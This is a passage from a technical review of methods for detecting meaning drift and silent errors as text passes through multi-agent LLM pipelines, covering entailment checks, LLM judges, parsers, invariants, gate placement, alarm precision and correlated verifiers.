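Cao and Dou set the thresholds using 145 outputs that a language model had labelled and a person had corrected. Accuracy was highest when they accepted entailment at a probability of 0.30 and contradiction at 0.65. The low entailment threshold suggests that these probabilities need calibrating, as QE scores do.

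They then passed claims through five small open models in a row, each instructed to write a concise verified summary for the next agent. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset and had too little evidence to confirm or refute them. The program compared every output with the original claim and classed 93.5% as equivalent after the first model. After the fifth, it classed 31.3% as equivalent, 28.9% as expanded, 20.7% as contradicted, 12.3% as drifted or lost, and 6.7% as contracted. Additions were over four times as common as pure losses, which a single similarity score would not have revealed. The average cosine with the original was still 0.81.

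When the same model filled all five places, 62.7% of the final outputs were equivalent, averaged over the five models. The models in the mixed chain always ran in the same order, so its worse result may come mostly from the fourth and fifth models. The word "verified" in the instruction may also have encouraged agents to add a verdict on the claim.

A language model can also judge entailment, but the wording of the question affects how well it does. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that 21 of 29 models scored at least 10 points lower when the question was worded "does it not follow" than with other negative wordings. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each lost at least 60 points. A monitor should therefore ask whether the claim follows, and the program can reverse the answer if it needs the negative.

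Negation in the texts themselves seems to cause less trouble. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) located an internal state that two small models used when reasoning about sentences with "did not". The same state worked for "never" and "failed to", although Phi-4 Mini's final answers were less stable than the state.

Changes of role are harder to detect. Baral averaged the margins of 13 measures for each kind of edit and got 0.333 for removing a negation but 0.035 for swapping the insurer and the insured. There were only 14 such swaps, and many of the measures react weakly to all edits. Still, a monitor that has to catch changes in who approved a price should test for them separately.

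### Questions and separate claims

A single entailment verdict on a long text doesn't show how much of the meaning changed. If a summary keeps nine of ten claims, drops one and adds another, neither text entails the other, so the summary gets the same verdict as a text about something else.

Cao and Dou therefore also split each output into factual units, at sentence boundaries, semicolons and joined clauses. "The film was released in 2002 and won three awards" becomes one unit about the release and one about the awards. The NLI model compares each unit with the original claim and any evidence. If neither supports it with a probability of at least 0.50, the unit counts as an unsupported addition:

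share of unsupported detail = unsupported units / all units.

In the mixed chain, this share rose from 6% after the first model to 59% after the fifth. Like FActScore, the measure misses deletions. An operator can find deletions by splitting the source into units and testing each one against the output. For the valve, this would give separate results for the prohibition, the condition, the reading and its provisional status.

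Splitting can also damage a claim. Without its condition, "must not be reopened until the pressure test passes" becomes "must not be reopened", which is too strong. A unit such as "won three awards" has lost its subject, the film. A splitter for obligations has to keep each rule together with its condition and subject.

A question-answering check automates the list of questions suggested earlier for defining drift. One model writes questions about the source, and another answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the output. In the valve example, the pressure would be 4.2 bar according to the source and 2.4 bar according to the output, and the answer to whether the valve can be reopened now would change from no to yes. Short answers are much easier to compare than whole texts, and ordinary code can often compare them. Questions written from the source reveal losses and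 altered values, but finding additions requires questions written from the output. The check will miss the loss of a hedge if no question covers it, such as whether the reading is provisional.

### LLM judges

An operator can also ask a language model how similar the two texts are. A capable model comparing the technician's note with the record would probably detect the reversed instruction, but the similarity score might not fall far enough to trigger an alarm, especially in a long document.

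In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges of similarity, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and altered one sentence in each by inserting a negation, swapping a name, or switching between "and" and "or". Each model then scored the similarity of the original and altered passages from 0 to 100.

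All seven judges gave higher scores to longer passages. If a score reflected the share of unchanged sentences, a passage of k sentences with one altered would get 100(k − 1)/k, or about 95 for 19 sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above that, consistently giving near-perfect scores to 19-sentence passages whose middle sentence had been negated. All the judges penalised negation most and swaps between "and" and "or" least, but those swaps can be serious. If a crew may reopen a valve after a pressure test *and* an inspection, changing "and" to "or" lets them skip one of the two.

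The surrounding text also affected the scores. In 19 of 21 combinations of judge and type of change, the judge was more lenient when the other sentences came from an unrelated article. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that a change conflicts with the text around it when the two are related. If so, a judge may be less likely to notice a false value that nothing else in the document contradicts, as is usually the case with a single gauge reading. The position of the change shifted scores by at most about one point for five of the judges, but by up to 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma 4.

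These scores may be correct, because two passages that differ in one sentence out of 19 are very similar. But overall similarity is the wrong measure for a monitor, which has to detect a change in any protected claim. Baral found that the judge's instructions make a large difference. DeepSeek's chat model, using a grading scheme that deducted one point per legal error, gave clauses with reversed force an average of 6.69 out of 10. In a comparison of prompts, the margin was 0.421 with instructions that followed the scheme closely and 0.687 with a plain request. The judge also gave an average of 4.72 when "must" became "may" but 8.02 when "may" became "must". It apparently treated adding an obligation as a less serious error than removing one, although both change the law.

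A measure that agrees with human ratings may still fail to detect such edits. Baral used ratings that five law students had given to 297 simplified insurance clauses. The judge's scores correlated with the average rating at 0.755. The difference in length between the two texts correlated at 0.641, higher than every embedding, BERTScore and entailment measure, because the students deducted points for errors and the most common error was an omission. Yet the length difference had a margin of only 0.011 on the edited statutes, so a study that selected measures by their agreement with people could have chosen one that barely distinguishes "must" from "may".

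### Parsing the document

A parser uses the structure of a particular kind of document. The scoring programs that Laban and colleagues wrote for DELEGATE-52 convert each document into structured data and then compare the data. For recipes, the data consist of ingredients (each with a name, quantity and unit), steps and tips, and the score is

sim = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips,

where each part is a similarity between 0 and 1. The program converts units before comparing quantities, so 200 g of butter equals 0.2 kg. It also ignores the order of the ingredient list. But 800 g is a different quantity, so the score falls, although only one character has changed.

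How far the total falls depends on the recipe. Suppose a recipe has ten equally weighted ingredients and a wrong quantity makes one of them worthless. The total then drops by 0.4 × 1/10, or 0.04. A cook would consider four times the butter a more serious error than that drop suggests. A benchmark needs a total to compare models, but a monitor can report the wrong quantity directly from the parsed data.

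For the valve, a parser could easily compare two JSON records field by field and report 2.4 against 4.2, "confirmed" against "provisional", and the changed action. The technician's note is free text, so the fields first have to be extracted from it, and a language model doing this may make the same mistakes as the stage under test. Parsers are therefore most reliable for documents that already have a strict format, such as ledgers, calendars and subtitles.

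Each parser in DELEGATE-52 has one function that reads the document, one that counts its elements and one that compares two versions and scores them. The team used existing libraries where it could, such as python-chess for chess games. AI agents did much of the programming, while a researcher reviewed their work and made the design decisions. In a sensitivity check, removing K of a document's N blocks had to lower the score to 1 − K/N or less. The team then ran trial edits, inspected round trips that scored below 0.1, and repaired the parser if it had rejected a correct document over something like quotation marks or extra spaces. They repeated this until they had fixed every problem they found. A pipeline with two document types needs only two parsers, but someone has to update them when the format changes.

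### Generic measures compared with the parsers

Laban and colleagues used their parsers to test whether a generic measure could have replaced them. They sampled 9,851 reconstructed documents from their main experiment, taking up to ten from each of 20 score bands in every domain. They calculated how closely each generic measure's ranking of the documents matched the parsers' ranking.

GPT-5.4 as a judge did best, with a rank correlation of 0.634. ROUGE-L scored nearly as high, at 0.624, and costs almost nothing to run. Three embedding models scored between 0.553 and 0.602, edit distance 0.530, GPT-5 Nano as a judge 0.526, and BERTScore 0.413. The version of BERTScore tested processes at most 512 tokens, while most documents had 2,000 to 5,000, so its result mainly reflects their beginnings.

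Some of these cases were easy because a model had returned a document that was far too short or too long. The team therefore repeated the comparison on about 4,600 cases where the two versions' lengths differed by no more than about a fifth. The judge's correlation fell to 0.474, so its scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variance in the parsers' ranking. ROUGE-L, edit distance and the best embedding model were all close to 0.40, and BERTScore fell to 0.284.

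The measures also erred in different directions. ROUGE-L and edit distance tended to give low scores to documents that the parsers rated as nearly intact, because a model had changed the layout or notation. Writing 0.2 kg for 200 g or reordering the ingredients would lower these scores. Embeddings and LLM judges tended to give high scores to documents with serious errors, because the text as a whole still looked right. This leniency is the more dangerous bias for silent corruption, though word-overlap measures are also lenient if an error changes only a digit. The GPT-5.4 judge cost $4 to $5 per 1,000 comparisons, which would have roughly doubled the cost of the experiment.

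One objection is that the comparison uses the parsers as the standard. A low correlation shows that a judge and a parser disagree, but not which of them is right. If the recipe parser missed a ruined instruction that GPT-5.4 noticed, the disagreement would count against GPT-5.4. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that an error goes undetected if the parser doesn't capture that aspect of the document, and they expect small biases to remain. They argue that the removal test and the repeated repairs keep such gaps small, and they cite the comparison itself as evidence that the parsers capture more than generic measures do.

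That last argument is circular because the comparison assumes the parsers are correct. The other two are better but incomplete. Removing blocks tests whether a parser detects deletions, and inspecting very low scores reveals correct documents that it rejected, but neither check would reveal a changed number that the parser ignores. The comparison used no human ratings, which could have settled many of the disagreements. The result is strong evidence that generic measures cannot replace these parsers, and weaker evidence about how often each measure is wrong.

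### Invariants and untouched content

An operator who can't justify a full parser can still test invariants, which are properties that a stage must leave unchanged. These tests are usually short programs that don't need to parse the rest of the text.

| Invariant | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The amounts add up to the same total | A lost entry, or one wrong amount | Errors that cancel, or an amount in the wrong category |
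| The number of entries is the same | Deletions and duplicates | Wrong values, or one deletion and one invention |
| The same identifiers appear | B-12 turning into B-21 | The right identifier beside the wrong value |
| Every number in the output occurs in the source | 2.4 in place of 4.2 | A correct number that now means something else |
| Protected text is identical, character by character | Any change to that text | Everything outside it |

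The rule about numbers would have stopped the valve record at once, but it would have missed the errors in the lorry story, where the number stayed the same. It can also raise false alarms, for example when a stage correctly converts 4.2 bar to 420 kilopascals, so the program needs to convert units before it compares the numbers.

The source or the task determines which invariants apply. For example, a stage that removes duplicate entries from a ledger should reduce the number of entries. An operator can then replace the requirement of equal counts with a weaker rule, such as requiring every entry in the output to appear in the input.

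*DocOps* applies this approach to Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. For each task, a program inspects the internal structure of the finished file, without a language model as judge. Structural checks test features such as formulas and heading levels, text anchors check for required words, and preservation checks confirm that content outside the requested edit, such as other worksheets, is unchanged.

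The internal structure matters because a file can look right and be broken. In one Excel task, an agent has to calculate the maintenance costs. A typed-in 9,125 would look the same as a formula with that result, but it would not change when the underlying entries did. The program therefore requires a formula, accepts several ways of writing it, and recalculates the total from the workbook. In a PowerPoint task, it checks for a real table, because an agent could have arranged text boxes to look like one. Text anchors are more limited. For the valve, an anchor that required the words "pressure test" would accept both "must pass the pressure test" and "pressure test recommended".

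To test the programs, a PhD candidate inspected 128 of their decisions and agreed with 122. Three of the disagreements were false passes and three were false alarms. In one false pass, an agent had reordered the slides correctly but also changed the size of the whole presentation, which the program didn't check. In one false alarm, the agent had removed a blank page correctly, but the program only accepted a particular internal code for the page break.

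The researchers also damaged 36 intact files in five ways each, and the programs caught 174 of the 180 errors. Of those 174, 72 were missing or unreadable files, which almost any check would catch. The programs caught 102 of the 108 subtler errors (94%), which affected content, structure and protected parts.

*DocOps* could check the requested edits with such precision because each task was designed with a known correct result. In a live pipeline, the correct result is rarely known. The preservation checks are easier to apply there because they need only the file before the edit, the file after it, and a statement of what the stage was allowed to change.

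### Why small steps can end far apart

Suppose that a pipeline has five stages and that a monitor compares each output with the one before. Every comparison gives a cosine of 0.97, and the monitor's threshold is 0.95, so every stage passes. Since arccos 0.97 is about 14 degrees, each stage has turned the vector by 14 degrees. If all five turns go in the same direction, the last output is 70 degrees from the source, and

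cos 70° ≈ 0.34.

The turns don't have to add up in this way. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, five unrelated turns would be nearly perpendicular to one another, and the final cosine would be about 0.97⁵, or 0.86, which is still below a threshold of 0.95. Later turns could also undo earlier ones. The five passes are compatible with all of these outcomes.

Adding up the usual drift scores from each step can understate the total drift from the source. Frias's guard and Cao and Dou both define drift as 1 − cosine, which is not a true distance, so the sum is not an upper limit on the total. Five steps of 0.03 add up to 0.15, but the drift from the source can be as high as 0.66. The angle is a true distance, so an operator who wants an upper limit has to add the angles instead.

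If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, so a chain of perfect equivalences would preserve the meaning however long it was. But real checks accept near misses. A judge might accept "needs to pass" for "must pass", then "should pass", then "should ideally pass", and finally "recommended". Each change is small, but "recommended" no longer states a requirement.

A monitor therefore has to compare each output with the source as well as with the previous handoff, as Cao and Dou did at all five stages. This is easy when the source is a single claim, as theirs were. With a long source, the operator can extract the protected claims once, have a person check the list, and test every later handoff against it. The record "reopen; pressure test recommended" would fail this test because it does not preserve the prohibition in the technician's note, even if each earlier stage had changed the meaning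 only slightly.

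## Where to place checks and how far to trust an alarm

A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop, flag or correct what passes. Suppose one stage copies a reading of 4.2 bar from a technician's note as 2.4, and the next stage uses it to write "pressure is well below the limit". A gate between the two stages can compare the figure with the note. A gate after the second stage receives no figure, so it needs the limit as well as the note to test whether the sentence would also be true at 4.2 bar. A gate's position affects what it can find because each stage can make content harder to check.

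*Maat* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' outputs against fixed rules. The system places its gates between agents to stop a wrong value before later agents build on it, for example by using an invented discount to produce an incorrect invoice.

### The Hallucination Snowball

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how well detectors find an error at successive stages of a pipeline. A Researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated growth rates and ratios, a Writer turned the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checked the prose for internal consistency. Only the Researcher saw the filings. Across 140 questions, a program planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

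Two detectors then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing any source. A "retrieval checker", written in ordinary code, compared the numbers with the correct answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's original output.

| Output examined | GPT-4o | Retrieval checker | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
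| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors lost the most at the step from Researcher to Analyst, where raw figures became calculations. A stronger judge would help at the start of the chain. Of four other models that checked the Researcher's output, Llama-3-70B found 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. All four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because a wrong dollar amount can still look plausible for a large company.

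In a further experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs. The gates were also ordinary code, and when one found a wrong figure, it added an instruction for the next agent to use the right one.

| | No check | End check | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
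| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They also give a formula for predicting survival. If gate k misses a share s_k of the errors, then

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

The measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounded or reformatted numbers that the gates failed to match, but the miss rates in the formula already include such failures. A better explanation is that the formula treats the gates' misses as independent. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% passed every gate, more than twice the prediction. The other two gates caught about five of the roughly 85 errors that got past the first. Fewer errors survived than passed the gates because later agents left out some of the wrong figures.

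### Position or information?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. Their experiment doesn't isolate timing, because the end check, by design, could not correct anything. The report was already finished, so the 2.3-point difference from the pipeline without checks, and the difference in quality between those two conditions, must come from variation between runs. The comparison that produced 58.4% and 16.2% is therefore largely between a pipeline that never corrects errors and one that does.

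The gates also had access to the ground truth. A live pipeline may have the source filing but not a list of correct answers, and a program that extracts the figures from the filing can make mistakes.

The paper describes nearly 90% of errors as unrecoverable once they are in the Writer's prose. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which the retrieval checker still found 67.1% of errors at the last stage. The 90% comes from the third gate, which flagged 10.7% of all 346 errors. But only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the text by then. If the flagged errors were among those, the gate caught about 43% of the remaining errors. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second.

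The first experiment has a similar problem. Its percentages also cover all 346 errors, including any that an agent had already dropped, so part of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% may be harmless. But a dropped figure can leave behind a wrong growth rate, which a search for the original figure would miss.

The first step of the chain provides better evidence that transformation hides errors. The retrieval checker lost 18.8 points there, while the share of wrong figures still in the text fell by only 4.6 points in the unchecked Gemini pipeline, so disappearing figures probably explain little of the checker's loss. This supports checking figures before a stage turns them into calculations or prose, and giving the checker access to the source. It is still unknown how well a check at the end of the chain would work if it had the source and could send the report back.

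### Keeping the evidence within reach

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much the source helps a judge by changing only what the judge could see. On a benchmark of claims with known sources, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim (guessing gives 0.5) and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the source. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of more than ten.

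In one example, an assistant replied that the passages it had found did not state the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them listed a price per square foot.

A gate doesn't need the whole source. On one dataset, using only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall, and mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 points. A handoff could therefore include a few source passages with its text. But the stage under test should not choose them, because a stage that has overlooked a sentence may also leave it out.

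A gate that cannot see the source can make answers worse if the pipeline acts on its feedback. In a test of instruction following, the initial answers met 84% of the constraints. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, they met 70%. Asking the model to revise without any feedback produced answers that met 87%.

Agents that clear their own history can lose evidence too. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researches questions on the web and writes its plan and verified facts to a memory store. When the conversation gets cluttered, the agent can erase everything except the question, its instructions and the memory. The researchers altered memory entries by hand in runs that had otherwise succeeded. The agent often noticed an alteration while the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation,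 but never after it had erased them.

This part of the study was qualitative, so it gives no detection rates. Zhu and colleagues call the later changes undetectable in principle, but that is too strong a claim for an agent that could have searched the web again. They propose storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact so that the agent can look it up again. For example, the valve pipeline could store the source note and line number with the value 4.2. The pointer helps only if the note is kept unchanged and a later stage opens it.

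### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a gate examines 10,000 handoffs, of which 0.5% are corrupted, with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

- Of the 50 corrupted handoffs, it flags 40 and passes 10.
- Of the 9,950 sound handoffs, it flags about 299.

That makes about 339 alarms, 40 of them true, so the precision is about 12%. In general, if π is the share of corrupted handoffs (the base rate), R the recall and F the false alarm rate, then

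precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to about 14%. At 80% recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% for half of the alarms to be true. False alarms also accumulate along a chain. A sound run through five such gates has a 14% chance of triggering at least one alarm if the gates err independently.

In the Snowball study, only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value, a precision of 99.6%. Singh and Pawar call the remaining 0.4% a false positive rate, but that term means the share of correct values that are rejected. Every question had two or three planted errors, so the 99.6% is a poor guide to precision in a pipeline where errors are rare.

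*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies the same problem in tools that check scientific papers for invented or inaccurate references. The table below shows some of the rates it measured and the resulting precision if 2% of references are wrong.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
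| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35.3% |

Database searches improved GPT-5.1's recall but not its precision, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned nothing. In the last row, the program decides the clear cases and passes only the rest to the model. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

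Low precision can be acceptable if responding to an alarm takes little effort. If a person needs two minutes per alarm, reviewing the 339 alarms takes about 11 hours, or 17 minutes for each real error. That is worth the time if the error might open a valve under pressure, but probably not if it affects the wording of an internal newsletter. Stopping the pipeline at every alarm would be much harder to justify.

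### When a second check helps

An operator can pass each flagged handoff to a second check and act only if both raise an alarm. If each check has a false alarm rate F and their errors have a correlation ρ, both flag the same sound handoff with probability

F² + ρF(1 − F).

The same formula, with R in place of F, gives the chance that both flag a corrupted one. For the 10,000 handoffs above, two checks of equal quality give these results:

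| Rule | Alarms | Errors caught (of 50) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 339 | 40 | 12% |
| Both must flag, ρ = 0 | 41 | 32 | 78% |
| Both must flag, ρ = 0.5 | 190 | 36 | 19% |
| Either may flag, ρ = 0 | 636 | 48 | 8% |
| Either may flag, ρ = 0.5 | 487 | 44 | 9% |

As with two return models in a round trip, the gain in precision depends on the errors being independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, most of the gain disappears.

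Correlations of that size occur among real judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. On one dataset, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar with nine models from seven families on entailment, the task that many checks of meaning rely on. The effective number of independent votes among n judges is

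n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges amount to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. "Right" means agreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been defensible readings of contested sentences.

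Other results suggest more diversity in models' errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. A low overlap does not by itself show independence, because the overlap expected from independent judges depends on how often they are wrong. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, the errors of two independent judges would overlap by about 5% if each is wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each is wrong 30% of the time.

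A judge's errors may also match those of the model it is checking. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judging model had written it. Hiding the answer and asking the question again did not solve the problem, because the model made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time.

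Using a different model as the reviewer can help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing itself.

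Using a different model for the second check does not help if both checks start from the same misreading. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that misunderstands what a program should do and then writes tests based on the same misunderstanding. The program passes, and a second agent that reads the first one's code or explanation may make the same mistake. In a pipeline, the model doing the second check should therefore read the source itself, not the first check's verdict.

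A check by a language model is often better paired with ordinary code than with a second language model. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based checker found all 553 faults that the researchers had planted in evidence for research claims, while language models given the same evidence found 57.7% or 61.8%. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that its programs found all 27 planted defects and a language model found 11. Both comparisons favour the programs, because the researchers had written rules for the kinds of fault they planted. A program that compares figures will miss a change from "must" to "should", so both kinds of check are still necessary.

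Each similar gate added in sequence helps less than the one before. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each error its own probability α of getting past a gate, with a higher α for errors that are harder to catch. The share of errors that pass k gates is the average of α^k, which is larger than the k-th power of the average α unless all errors are equally hard to catch.

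In Han's example, a gate misses 30% of errors on average, and the verdicts of two gates on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. The second gate receives only the errors that the first missed, which tend to be harder to detect, and misses 51% of them. The third misses 62% of those that reach it. After five gates, 4.9% of the errors remain, compared with 0.24% if the gates were independent. If every gate of a given kind misses some errors, adding more gates of that kind will not catch them. These figures come from a mathematical model, but the gates in the Snowball study behaved in much the same way.

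### Measuring recall in use

Counting true and false alarms gives a gate's precision but not its recall, because the count leaves out the errors the gate misses. An operator can estimate recall by planting errors in sound handoffs, as described earlier for quality estimation. In a chain, it is best to plant each error at the stage where it would normally arise and let the later stages run, so that each gate is tested on the error in the form it would have in practice. These runs have to stay separate from live output.

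The planted errors should sometimes come in pairs. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, gave two models simulated trading and tool-use records with zero, one or two rule violations. In five of six comparisons, the models were less likely to report a given violation when a second one was present, and the median drop in recall across all six was 27 percentage points. The model that most often found both violations also reported problems in 98 of 100 records that had none, so a test without such records would have made it look like the better auditor.

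An answer key can also be wrong. In an earlier version of Xue's test, one change to a record broke two rules, but the key listed only one, so a model that correctly reported the other violation lost points.

Planted errors cover only the kinds that someone thought of, and Han recommends testing gates on real errors from the relevant stage. Finding real errors requires audits, in which a person compares a random sample of passed handoffs with the source. When errors are rare, the sample has to be large. In the example with 10,000 handoffs, only 10 of about 9,660 passes are corrupted, so an audit of 500 passes would usually find none. Finding none would be compatible with as many as 58 missed errors, which would make the recall 41% instead of 80%.

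An operator can get more from the same effort by auditing risky handoffs more often, such as long documents or those that scored just above the threshold. Each error found then has to count for more than one. If the audit had a probability qᵢ of selecting handoff i, the estimated number of missed errors is

Σ 1/qᵢ,

where the sum covers the errors the audit found. Handoffs that look safe still need some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out the errors that look most convincing.

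Each stage needs its own threshold because error rates and the cost of an error differ between stages. With the recall and false alarm rate used above, a gate after a transcription stage that corrupts 2% of its outputs would have a precision of 35%. The same gate after a reformatting stage that corrupts 0.1% would have a precision of under 3%. If a review costs $2 and a missed error costs $400, it pays to review any handoff with more than a 0.5% risk of error. If a missed error costs only $20, the risk must exceed 10% for a review to pay off.

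A few severe failures barely change an average score, so a dashboard for the whole pipeline should also show the share of outputs below the threshold and the results for the worst-performing group of inputs.

### Keeping the judge fixed

A change in scores can come from the judge instead of the pipeline. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Yuchen Zhu, gives an extreme example. ChatGPT scored the same eight stored Gemini outputs using three versions of a judging prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the original prompt, 8 with the second version and 10 with the third. All eight outputs counted as having a broken structure under the original prompt, and none did under the other two.

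The eight outputs show that revising the judge's prompt can reverse its verdict on unchanged outputs, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Zhu recommends recording the judge's version with every score and never averaging scores across versions. The same applies to the pipeline's own prompts. Operators should test changes to those prompts on a small share of traffic first and be able to revert them.

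Replacing the judge model can change the verdicts more than rewriting the prompt does. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had different versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 papers. With one prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Across several changes of prompt and software, the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points, while any one model's acceptance rate moved by at most 25 points. An operator who upgraded the judge and kept the old threshold would have seen a sudden rise in alarms even though the pipeline being checked had not changed.

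Recording the model's name is not always enough, because the provider may change how it runs the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers that one fixed model version gave in June and August. The model used extended reasoning for 59% of the repeated questions in June and for all of them in August. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score might not have shown the change.

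Having the judge regularly score a fixed set of handoffs with known verdicts helps distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the pipeline. If those scores move, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while scores on live traffic fall, the pipeline or its inputs have probably changed. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, stores the judge's identity with each run, along with the average score, the median and the share of items that triggered an alert. It compares each run with baselines from two earlier periods. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests methods for telling the two causes apart. It changes the judge on purpose, either by switching to a smaller model or by telling the same model to grade more strictly.

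### What the checks cost

The gates in the Snowball study made no calls to a language model, so they added only about 0.9 seconds in total to a pipeline whose agents took 3 to 5 seconds each. An LLM judge at every handoff could add about as much delay as the stages themselves. The price of the calls is often a smaller concern. The GPT-5.4 judge in the document-editing benchmark cost $4 to $5 per 1,000 comparisons. At that rate, 10,000 checks would cost $40 to $50, far less than 11 hours of a reviewer's time.

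A check that uses few resources can waste more than it saves if it depends on the same tools as the stage it checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of the choice between an automatic test and an independent reviewer. The test uses fewer resources and works well until a tool it shares with the pipeline degrades, but the reviewer keeps working after that. The operator can't observe the tool's state and has to infer it from a noisy signal, such as disagreement between the two checks. Continually sending a small random share of handoffs to the reviewer would keep that signal available.

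A correct alarm also does little good if the next stage doesn't act on it. After the first Snowball gate flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the Analyst's output still contained 70.2% of the wrong figures. Most were gone by the end of the chain, but in 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught (32.7%), the agents dropped the wrong figure without supplying the right one. Singh and Pawar consider the resulting gaps the main reason for the reports' lower quality scores. The scores measured internal consistency without reference to the filings, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a number missing.

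Singh and Pawar expect that putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input would work better than telling the agent in a note to use it, but they did not test this. If the handoff is a structured record, ordinary code can overwrite the wrong field before the next stage reads it. This is safe only when the gate has the correct value from the source, because otherwise a false alarm would replace a correct value with a wrong one.
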